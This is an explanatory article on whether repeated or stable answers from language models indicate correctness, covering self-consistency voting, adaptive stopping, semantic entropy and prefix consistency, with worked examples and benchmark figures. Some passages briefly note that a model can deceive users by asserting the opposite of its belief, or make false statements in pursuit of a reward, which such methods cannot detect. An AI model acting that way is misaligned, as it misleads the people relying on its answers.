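# Stable answers and agreed answers in language models as evidence of correctness, calibration and honesty

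## What agreement and stability measure

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It usually picks each one partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers and users use this variation to judge how reliable an answer is. Some ask the question many times and count how many of the answers agree. Others have the model redo part of its reasoning, reflect further or respond to an objection, and then check whether its answer has changed. In both cases, they take a steady answer as a sign of a correct one.

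Agreement is the share of fresh, independent samples that give the most common answer. Stability is the chance that the model repeats an answer after a later step that builds on earlier text. Writers often call both "consistency", although a model can score high on one and low on the other. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that the word also stands for factual alignment and for logical soundness.

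### How one question gets several answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In a toy example from their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and four candidate words have probabilities of 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that"). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

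Temperature is a setting that controls how much the drawn words vary. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves all four words with probabilities near 0.25. A low temperature therefore makes answers repeat, whether or not they are right.

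Users can no longer always set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists sampling parameters as removed on Claude Sonnet 5. The providers of these models decide how much the answers vary, which makes agreement figures harder to compare across models.

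Most current systems write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lyu and colleagues use a school problem that asks how many trees workers planted if a grove had 15 trees before and 21 afterwards. In a typical chain, the model subtracts 15 from 21 and gets 6. It might instead count up from 15 and also get 6, or mistakenly add the numbers and get 36. Because different chains can end in the same answer, the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it. The answer distribution is the set of these probabilities for all possible answers. It describes how often the model would give each answer if someone sampled the same prompt afresh many times.

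*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's repeated answers as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The set of possible answers may be infinite, and the observer does not know it in advance. The distribution's spread varies a good deal. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) summarises it by an "effective number of answers", which is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This number is ten when ten answers are equally likely and one when a single answer is certain. For a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times, the median was about thirteen.

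### Agreement and the repeatability of the majority

To measure agreement, one draws n samples, finds the most common answer and divides its count by n. Self-consistency, also called majority voting, is the method of sampling several chains and returning that most common answer. (When answers are free prose, someone must first decide which of them mean the same thing, as the method called semantic entropy does.)

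Suppose a model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Over many samples, its agreement is 0.6. Two fresh samples match if both are X or both are Y, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Small batches overstate agreement. A batch of two has an agreement of 1 if the samples match and 0.5 if they don't, which averages 0.76.

Majority voting samples a batch of answers from the model and keeps the most common one. The repeatability of the majority is the chance that a new batch has the same most common answer as the last, and it rises quickly with batch size.

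| Samples per batch | Chance that the majority is X | Chance that two batches have the same majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If a model answers X in 60% of samples and Y in 40%, that split stays the same after two majority votes of 101 samples both return X, although the repeated result may make someone feel close to certain. Neither the split nor the result of the vote depends on which answer is true. If Y is right, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

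*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general form of this result. If there are K independent votes and m possible answers, and the top answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by γ, the vote returns the top answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). For the 60/40 model and 101 votes, the formula guarantees only 0.87, while the true probability is 0.98. It still shows that the chance of any other outcome shrinks exponentially as votes accumulate. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as an amplifier of the most common answer, because voting removes sampling noise but leaves any systematic error in place. Ota and colleagues' procedure keeps sampling until it can certify, at a chosen error rate, that an answer is the model's most common one. They describe this guarantee as distinct from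 correctness.

Repeated answers under fresh resampling therefore provide no evidence beyond what agreement already provides. If the samples are independent and the model, prompt and settings stay the same, the answer distribution determines the probability of every pattern of repetition, including how often two samples match and how often the majority answers of two batches match. A second batch can only improve the estimate of that distribution, and pooling the two batches and computing agreement once would give the same information.

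The argument needs a small refinement, because agreement is only one number taken from the distribution. If X keeps its probability of 0.6 but the other 0.4 is spread over hundreds of rare answers, two samples match with a probability barely above 0.36, yet X is the most common answer in almost every batch, even a small one. Repeatability then reflects the top answer's lead over its nearest rival, which agreement doesn't measure. The first batch of samples already contains that information, though, if the other answers are counted as well as the top one.

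Bay and Yearick used the same Llama model to test the assumption that a problem's success rate stays the same from session to session. They ran five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem and found that the rate varied hardly more than chance allows. The correlation between attempts in the same session was about 0.0007, where 0 means that attempts are independent and 1 means that each session is all right or all wrong. The test covered only one small model at one temperature. The assumption would fail if a provider updated a hosted model between two batches, and a change in the majority answer would then reveal the update.

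### Stability after a later step

A separate quantity can be measured only when the model answers again with earlier text in its context. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first part of a chain of thought and has the model write the rest again. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its previous answers in context. In multi-agent debate, which *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies, several instances of a model answer, read one another's answers and answer again. The earlier text can also include a user's objection to an answer.

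| Later step | Earlier text in view | The answer is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing part of the reasoning | The opening of the model's own chain | The new ending leads to the same answer |
| Reflecting or answering again | The model's own earlier answer or answers | The next answer repeats the last |
| Facing a challenge | The model's answer and an objection to it | The model keeps its answer |
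| Reading other agents | Answers from other instances | The model keeps its answer after reading them |

The answer distribution does not determine any of these. The 60/40 model, for example, could work in two ways. In the first, the opening of each chain settles the answer, so redoing the ending always gives the same answer and stability is 1. In the second, the opening has no effect on the answer, and the model chooses between X and Y in the last line. Redoing the ending then gives X with probability 0.6 whatever the first answer was, so the average stability is 0.52, the same as the match rate for fresh samples. Agreement is 0.6 in both cases, so no number of fresh final answers would distinguish them.

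Stability also depends on the text the model is given before it answers. An answer may stay the same after a rewritten ending but change after a mild objection, so a stability figure means little without a description of that text. Earlier text can also shift the distribution of answers. When Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write a sequence of answers to a multiple-choice question, the average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Independent samples cannot drift like this because each one starts from the same prompt.

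A model's answer can move and then settle without getting closer to the truth. A martingale shows how. It is a quantity that changes over time but whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose an urn holds six white balls and four black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. On the first draw, the share of white rises from 6/10 to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is still exactly 0.6. At every later draw, too, the expected share equals the current one. The early draws push the share up or down, but each further draw matters less, and the share eventually settles near a value that depends on chance and that nobody could have predicted at the start.

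Choi and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model of debate, an agent's probability of giving the right answer is a martingale from round to round, so debate does not raise it on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) explicitly links this result to the urn, with each neighbour's answer acting like one more ball. Kim and colleagues use the martingale condition to test coherence. A model fails the test if its probabilities move in a predictable direction as it rereads its own answers, and they found such failures in the early answers. Both groups use "beliefs" to mean only a model's probabilities over possible answers.

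### Four things a steady answer might show

A single answer is correct if it matches the truth. Calibration and discrimination are properties of a score, such as agreement or stability, across many answers.

Calibration is the match between stated or implied probabilities and the share of answers that are right. For agreement to serve as a probability, about 60% of the majority answers should be correct on questions where agreement is near 0.6. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Lyu and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A hundred answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, have an ECE of 0.2. Lyu and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score instead, because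 ECE is sensitive to the size of the bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A well-calibrated score can still discriminate poorly. If a model is right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 on every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't be used to pick out the errors. Conversely, a score of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Iwase and colleagues compute AUROC within each problem and then average, because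 a score can have a high AUROC across a pool of problems just by being higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

A model is honest when it asserts what it believes, even if the belief is false. "Belief" here means what the model takes to be true, which may differ from its probability of producing a given answer. A model that repeats a common error it believes is therefore honest. A model may also believe the correct answer but tell a user the opposite, which is dishonest even if it does so in every sample and whenever it is challenged.

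People who rely on agreement argue that right answers concentrate on one value while wrong ones scatter, so a vote can recover the right answer even when the model seldom reaches it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the model is right only 30% of the time. People who prefer stability argue that when a model redoes part of its reasoning, it tends to reach the same answer again if the reasoning was correct and does so less often if it was faulty, as Iwase and colleagues found. Sceptics of both signals argue that neither helps when a model repeats the same mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) makes this argument about voting, where more samples only reinforce a wrong answer that is already the most likely one.

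## The view that agreement is evidence of correctness

Many problems have one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model works through such a problem several times, sound reasoning should reach the same answer each time, while faulty reasoning can go wrong at different steps and reach different answers.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) based self-consistency on the hypothesis that agreement is evidence of correctness. They compared this to how people become more confident in a result when different ways of thinking lead them to it.

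### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They sampled several chains of reasoning, took a vote over the final answers, and compared the result with the answer from a single chain generated by greedy decoding.

In one of their test problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. The two chains reached the right answer by different routes, and a vote would favour it over the greedy answer of 40.

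Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

All of these models are long out of date, but the gains made voting a standard technique. The gains were smaller on commonsense questions. PaLM-540B improved by 6.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and by 3.5 points on the harder part of the ARC science questions. In most cases, 5 or 10 chains gave most of the benefit.

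Two comparisons suggest that the improvement came from agreement between different chains and not just from extra computation. Accuracy rose much less when the researchers sampled the same number of chains but kept only the one to which the model gave the highest probability. They also shuffled the examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times and took a vote over the 40 greedy answers, which reached 19.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled chains.

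On GSM8K, the share of sampled answers that matched the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues proposed treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

### The right answer only has to be the most common one

Despite its name, majority voting doesn't need a majority. The right answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even if the wrong answers together are far more common.

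*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a model that is right 30% of the time. Suppose it gives two wrong answers 15% of the time each and four more 10% of the time each. A vote over 40 samples is then right about 80% of the time, and a vote over 100 samples is right more than 97% of the time. If the model instead gives only two wrong answers, one 40% of the time and the other 30%, a single sample is still right 30% of the time, but a large vote will almost always return the more common wrong answer.

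Knowing how often a model is right isn't enough to work out how well voting will do. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about researchers' logs of model outputs. Many logs mark each response as right or wrong without recording which wrong responses match, and these marks generally don't determine how accurate a vote would be or how much adding more votes would help.

The condition often fails. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* tested gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 competition mathematics problems. For both models, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems. The case for agreement is about what usually happens, and it depends on how widely wrong answers scatter.

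Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this premise on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating plain-language questions into database queries. For each input, they sampled many outputs and scored the similarity of every pair. They then ran statistical tests on three versions of the premise. One version is that a right output resembles the other outputs more than a wrong output does. Another is that right outputs are more similar to one another than wrong outputs are. They found that the premise held widely, to an extent that depended on the version and the dataset.

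This result follows partly from how answers are graded. If an output counts as right when it overlaps enough with a reference text, two right outputs will usually resemble each other too. But wrong outputs could have resembled each other just as closely, and then the premise behind voting would have failed.

### Stopping when the leader is unlikely to change

Sampling 40 chains for every question takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary for many of them. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) proposed sampling one chain at a time and stopping when the leading answer is unlikely to change. They based the decision to stop on how likely the same answer would be to come out on top if the sampling were run again. This repeatability of the majority can be high even when agreement is low.

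Their main stopping rule uses only the vote counts of the two most common answers. It initially treats every possible split between them as equally likely, then updates on the votes so far. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leader's true share of the votes for these two answers follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Sampling stops when the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 0.95. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) interprets this probability as the chance that the leader would stay ahead after unlimited further sampling.

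The following table applies the rule to questions on which the model has given only two different answers.

| Votes for leader and runner-up | Agreement | Probability that the leader is truly ahead | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 6 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 | No |
| 60 and 40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | Yes |

Agreement is 0.6 in both of the last two rows, but only the larger sample is large enough to establish which answer leads. Conversely, four unanimous samples and a 60–40 split over a hundred samples give nearly the same confidence about which answer leads, although they suggest very different answer distributions. The stopping rule reduces the number of samples but adds no evidence that the leading answer is right.

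Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three models. On average, it used 3.3 times fewer samples than drawing a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. On mathematics problems, for example, the average number of samples fell from 40 to 13.8, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%.

Later work offers stronger guarantees. *EMS* (2026) gives the simplest, for votes among several agents. Voting stops once the remaining votes couldn't change the result. With nine voters, this takes at least five votes.

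The CITE procedure of Ota and colleagues addresses two weaknesses of the earlier rule. First, checking the votes after every sample gives chance more opportunities to produce a misleading lead. CITE's error rate for certifying a leader holds no matter when the user stops. Second, the model's most common answer might not have appeared yet. An answer with a probability of 0.3 has a 2.8% chance of being absent from ten samples, and this chance falls quickly with more samples. CITE certifies a candidate only when it is clearly ahead of the runner-up and clearly more probable than any answer still unseen. When two answers are close, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

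### Three ways to measure agreement in a sample

Lyu and colleagues compared agreement with two other scores for a set of sampled answers. One divides the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, by the highest entropy possible for that number of distinct answers, then subtracts the result from one. The other, the first-to-second gap, is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common.

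| Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Entropy score | First-to-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split 7, 2 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Five the same, five all different | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Split 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All different | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement is the same in the third and fourth rows, although in the fourth row two answers are tied and the choice between them is arbitrary. Lyu and colleagues cite this kind of overconfidence as the reason to look beyond agreement. The other two scores don't distinguish an even split between two answers from ten different answers, because they are zero in both cases. If one of the two tied answers is right, picking either at random gives a 50% chance of success, while picking one of ten different answers at random gives at most a 10% chance.

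The researchers drew 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets and compared each measure with the outcomes using the Brier score, where lower is better. For GPT-4, the gap scored 0.114, entropy 0.116 and agreement 0.119. The better of two methods that had the model state its confidence scored 0.154. For LLaMA-70B, agreement was best at 0.154, followed by the gap at 0.165 and entropy at 0.182. A confidence score based on the probability of the generated text did much worse, at 0.252.

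All three measures usually beat the alternatives, and the choice among them mattered less. Agreement worked better for most of the open models, while the gap and entropy worked better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback explained the difference, but they had no matched pair of models to test this. They recommended the gap as a default because it was at or near the top in most settings. Even three to five samples noticeably improved calibration.

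### Semantic entropy

Deciding whether two answers are the same is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but harder for sentences. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could be extended to open-ended questions with a good test of whether two texts agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) supplied such a test and used it to define semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning rather than in wording.

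The calculation has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. **Test for mutual entailment.** One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. **Cluster.** Compare each new answer with one member of every existing cluster. Add it to the cluster whose meaning it shares, or start a new cluster if there is none.
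4. **Compute the entropy.** Find the probability p of each cluster, multiply it by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. In symbols, this is −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1. If each cluster's probability is its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of about 2.30 nats.

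The clustering step can change the entropy a good deal. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but 0.33 if the first two count as one.

An entropy estimate of 0 doesn't prove that the model would never give another answer, because a meaning with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in ten samples about 35% of the time. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, therefore estimate a range of plausible entropies and keep sampling until the range is narrow enough. This method resembles adaptive stopping for votes, but it estimates how much the answers vary in meaning rather than which answer is most likely. It detected errors as well as the standard method with only 59% as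 many samples.

### How well semantic entropy found errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on OPT models, an early family of open language models. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, where the model reads a passage first, and TriviaQA, where it must rely on what it learned in training. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA. As the argument for agreement predicts, sampled answers varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The difference was smaller on CoQA, with averages of 1.77 and 1.27.

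Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a larger test of six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematics word problems. For each question, they generated ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a low temperature to judge accuracy. They used GPT-3.5 to test the answers for entailment.

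Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy was clearly the best of these, but an AUROC of 0.790 means it still misorders about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

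The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers used the entropy of the answers to score the claim. These scores detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

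Clustering sometimes caused false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the entailment test put the answers in separate clusters, so the method flagged them as unreliable.

### Which errors the method covers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, in response to identical instructions.

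They explicitly exclude three other sources of error:

- consistent mistakes that a model learned from false training data, such as common misconceptions
- false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

They state that the method "does not guarantee factuality" because it doesn't help when outputs are systematically bad. Kuhn and colleagues had already written that it offers no protection against deception. The method's developers thus concede that a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample and receive an entropy of 0.

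Farquhar and colleagues claim that arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, were common enough for the method to be useful. The AUROC figures cover every wrong answer, including those the method can't detect, and semantic entropy still outperformed a classifier that can in principle detect other kinds of error. They reasonably concluded from their data that confabulations were a principal category of errors, but the share of arbitrary errors depends on the model and the questions. They had made the questions harder by removing the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

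### Where agreement still helps

In more recent tests, voting helped weaker models most. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compares one sample with a vote over ten samples on six short-answer benchmarks. With voting, average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 74.0% to 77.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 81.4% to 82.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

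*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern on the admission test for American law schools. Voting over five samples raised small models' accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. These models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions. Frontier models were unanimous on 89–97% of questions and gained almost nothing, partly because they usually repeated their few wrong answers in all five samples. But voting did little harm to the strongest models. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 wrong first answers out of 1,037 questions and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. For one small model, it corrected 98 answers but changed 58 correct answers to wrong ones.

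Harder problems leave more room for disagreement. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. They then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the voted answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. They seldom replaced an answer under this rule, and never did when they required seven or eight to agree.

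When the original vote was wrong, the eight new responses usually failed to agree sufficiently on any answer, rather than settling on the same wrong one. Errors on these problems often scattered, as Wang and colleagues had supposed, and low agreement could have served as a warning.

Attempts to improve on plain majority voting have had little success. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) is mostly critical of voting, but it also tested seven methods that give more weight to responses in which the model appears more confident. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than majority voting after correction for the number of comparisons. Agreement is also somewhat informative as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and a correct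 majority in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it examined, although none was stronger than 0.6.

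## The view that stability is better evidence of correctness

A majority vote counts every chain of reasoning equally, however sound its argument, so it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. People who prefer stability want to identify the better chains so that a well-supported minority answer can win. Some earlier studies found that weighting votes by a model's apparent confidence improves on a plain vote, but Iwase and colleagues found that such confidence often fails to separate right chains from wrong ones on difficult problems. They instead have the model redo the end of each chain, and they check whether the answer stays the same.

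They call this signal prefix consistency, because the model starts again from the opening, or prefix, of its own chain. A sound opening should lead back to the same answer, while a faulty one may lead to a different wrong answer each time.

### Redoing the last quarter of a chain

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw a chain of reasoning and record its answer.
2. **Cut.** Keep the first 75% of the chain's tokens and discard the rest, including the answer.
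3. **Rewrite.** Have the model continue from the kept text to a second answer.
4. **Score.** Give an answer a score of 1 if it appears both times, or 0.5 if it appears once.
5. **Vote.** Raise the score to a chosen power and add it to that answer's total. After repeating these steps for many chains, return the answer with the highest total.

Iwase and colleagues try powers of one, two and three, which they call linear, quadratic and cubic weighting. Under these weightings, an answer that appears twice counts two, four or eight times as much as one that appears once.

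Suppose five of seven chains give the wrong answer, 40, and the other two give the right answer, 25. When the model rewrites the endings, both chains that gave 25 give it again, while the five that gave 40 give five different new answers.

| Method | Total for 25 | Total for 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote on first answers | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Linear | 2 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1.25 | 25 |
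| Cubic | 2 | 0.625 | 25 |

Linear weighting always gives the same result as a plain vote over all first and second answers combined. Only higher powers give an answer extra weight for recurring.

A rewritten ending takes fewer tokens than a new chain because the model doesn't have to generate the kept text again. One chain plus one rewritten ending took 1.25 to 1.34 times as many tokens as a single chain on four of the five models tested, and 1.49 to 1.60 times as many on the fifth.

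### How a minority answer can win

The method depends on two reproduction rates: r_C, the chance that the model repeats a right answer after rewriting the ending, and r_W, the same chance for a wrong answer.

Iwase and colleagues prove a theorem for problems with only two possible answers. Let π be the share of first answers that are right. If a chain's two answers differ, they receive equal weight and cancel out, so only matching pairs affect the result. Both answers are right with probability π × r_C, and both are wrong with probability (1 − π) × r_W. Over many chains, the right answer therefore wins if

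π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W,

which rearranges to

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

A plain vote needs π above one half. The new threshold is lower whenever right answers recur more often than wrong ones, and it is the same for linear, quadratic and cubic weighting.

On a set of science problems, GPT-OSS-120B had an r_C of 0.66 and an r_W of 0.223. These rates give a threshold of 0.223 / 0.883, or about 25%. If 30% of first answers were right, 19.8% of chains would give the right answer twice and 15.6% would give the wrong answer twice, so the right answer would be the more common repeated answer.

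This calculation is only illustrative, because the measured rates come from problems with many possible answers, where a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. With two possible answers, a wrong answer could only change to the right one, and rewriting the endings would raise the share of right answers from 30% to 74%. Iwase and colleagues saw no rise near that size. In most of their tests, the share of right answers among the rewritten endings was within a few percentage points of the share among the originals.

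If rewriting leaves the share of right answers unchanged, prefix consistency has no advantage on a two-answer problem. As many chains must switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the chains that stay right can outnumber those that stay wrong only if right answers were already in the majority. The theorem holds, but it can help a right answer that starts in the minority only where rewriting makes right answers more common.

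The method can still help when there are more than two answers. Suppose the right answer has a share of 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest is scattered among other answers. Suppose also that rewriting leaves these shares unchanged and that the two leading answers are reproduced at the rates measured for GPT-OSS-120B. Under the researchers' general formula, cubic weighting gives an answer with share p and reproduction rate r an average of p × (0.25 + 0.75r) per chain. The right answer then wins with 0.22, against 0.17 for the leading wrong answer. With linear weighting, the wrong answer wins by 0.40 to 0.30.

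### How often answers came back

Iwase and colleagues tested five open reasoning models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral on 100 science problems from FrontierScience-Olympiad and 93 mathematics contest problems from AIME 2025, Brumo 2025 and the February 2026 HMMT. They sampled 128 chains per problem, or 64 for Ministral3-14B. For two of the four benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of answers that came back.

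| Model | Science, right | Science, wrong | AIME, right | AIME, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 22.3 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 | 14.0 | 87.8 | 42.6 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 | 24.7 | 74.7 | 38.2 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 | 37.5 | 69.5 | 43.2 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 | 26.0 | 77.3 | 26.1 |

Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap ranged from 7.4 percentage points for Nemotron2-9B on science to 60.3 points for Nemotron3-30B on Brumo. The gap also appeared on problems that a model solved less than half the time, where a plain vote is most likely to fail.

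Right answers came back more often on easier problems, while the rate for wrong answers depended little on difficulty. The gap between the two rates was therefore widest on easy problems, where voting least needs improvement. Wrong answers were more persistent in mathematics than in science. The researchers suggest that a mathematical error may be a miscalculation that fits with the rest of the reasoning chain, while a scientific error may reflect a vaguer gap in knowledge, but they did not test this.

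They also measured how well prefix consistency ranked a problem's right chains above its wrong ones. They compared it with scores based on token probabilities, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being right. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, typically around 0.7. For GPT-OSS-120B on science, its AUROC was 0.719, and the next best measure's was 0.570. For Ministral3-14B, P(True) and the scores based on token probabilities all had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

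In the other five combinations, a token-probability score did better than prefix consistency twice, both times for GPT-OSS-120B, and P(True) did better three times, all for Nemotron2-9B. On three of the benchmarks, each model had judged which of its own answers were equivalent, which could have biased the results, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo those judgments for four of the models. Prefix consistency kept its lead in nine of these 12 combinations and remained behind in the other three.

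### Accuracy and token savings

Better ranking improved accuracy modestly. The next table compares a plain vote with cubic weighting on the science problems, with a budget of one million generated tokens per problem.

| Model | Plain vote (%) | Cubic weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.3 | 53.7 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 20.3 | 19.9 |
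| Ministral3-14B | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Some gains were larger. On AIME, with the same budget, quadratic weighting raised Ministral3-14B's accuracy from 53.5% to 59.5%.

Cubic weighting looks more impressive when measured by the tokens it saves. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to achieve 99% of the improvement of a very large plain vote over a single chain. Cubic weighting needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote, and 21 times fewer in the best case.

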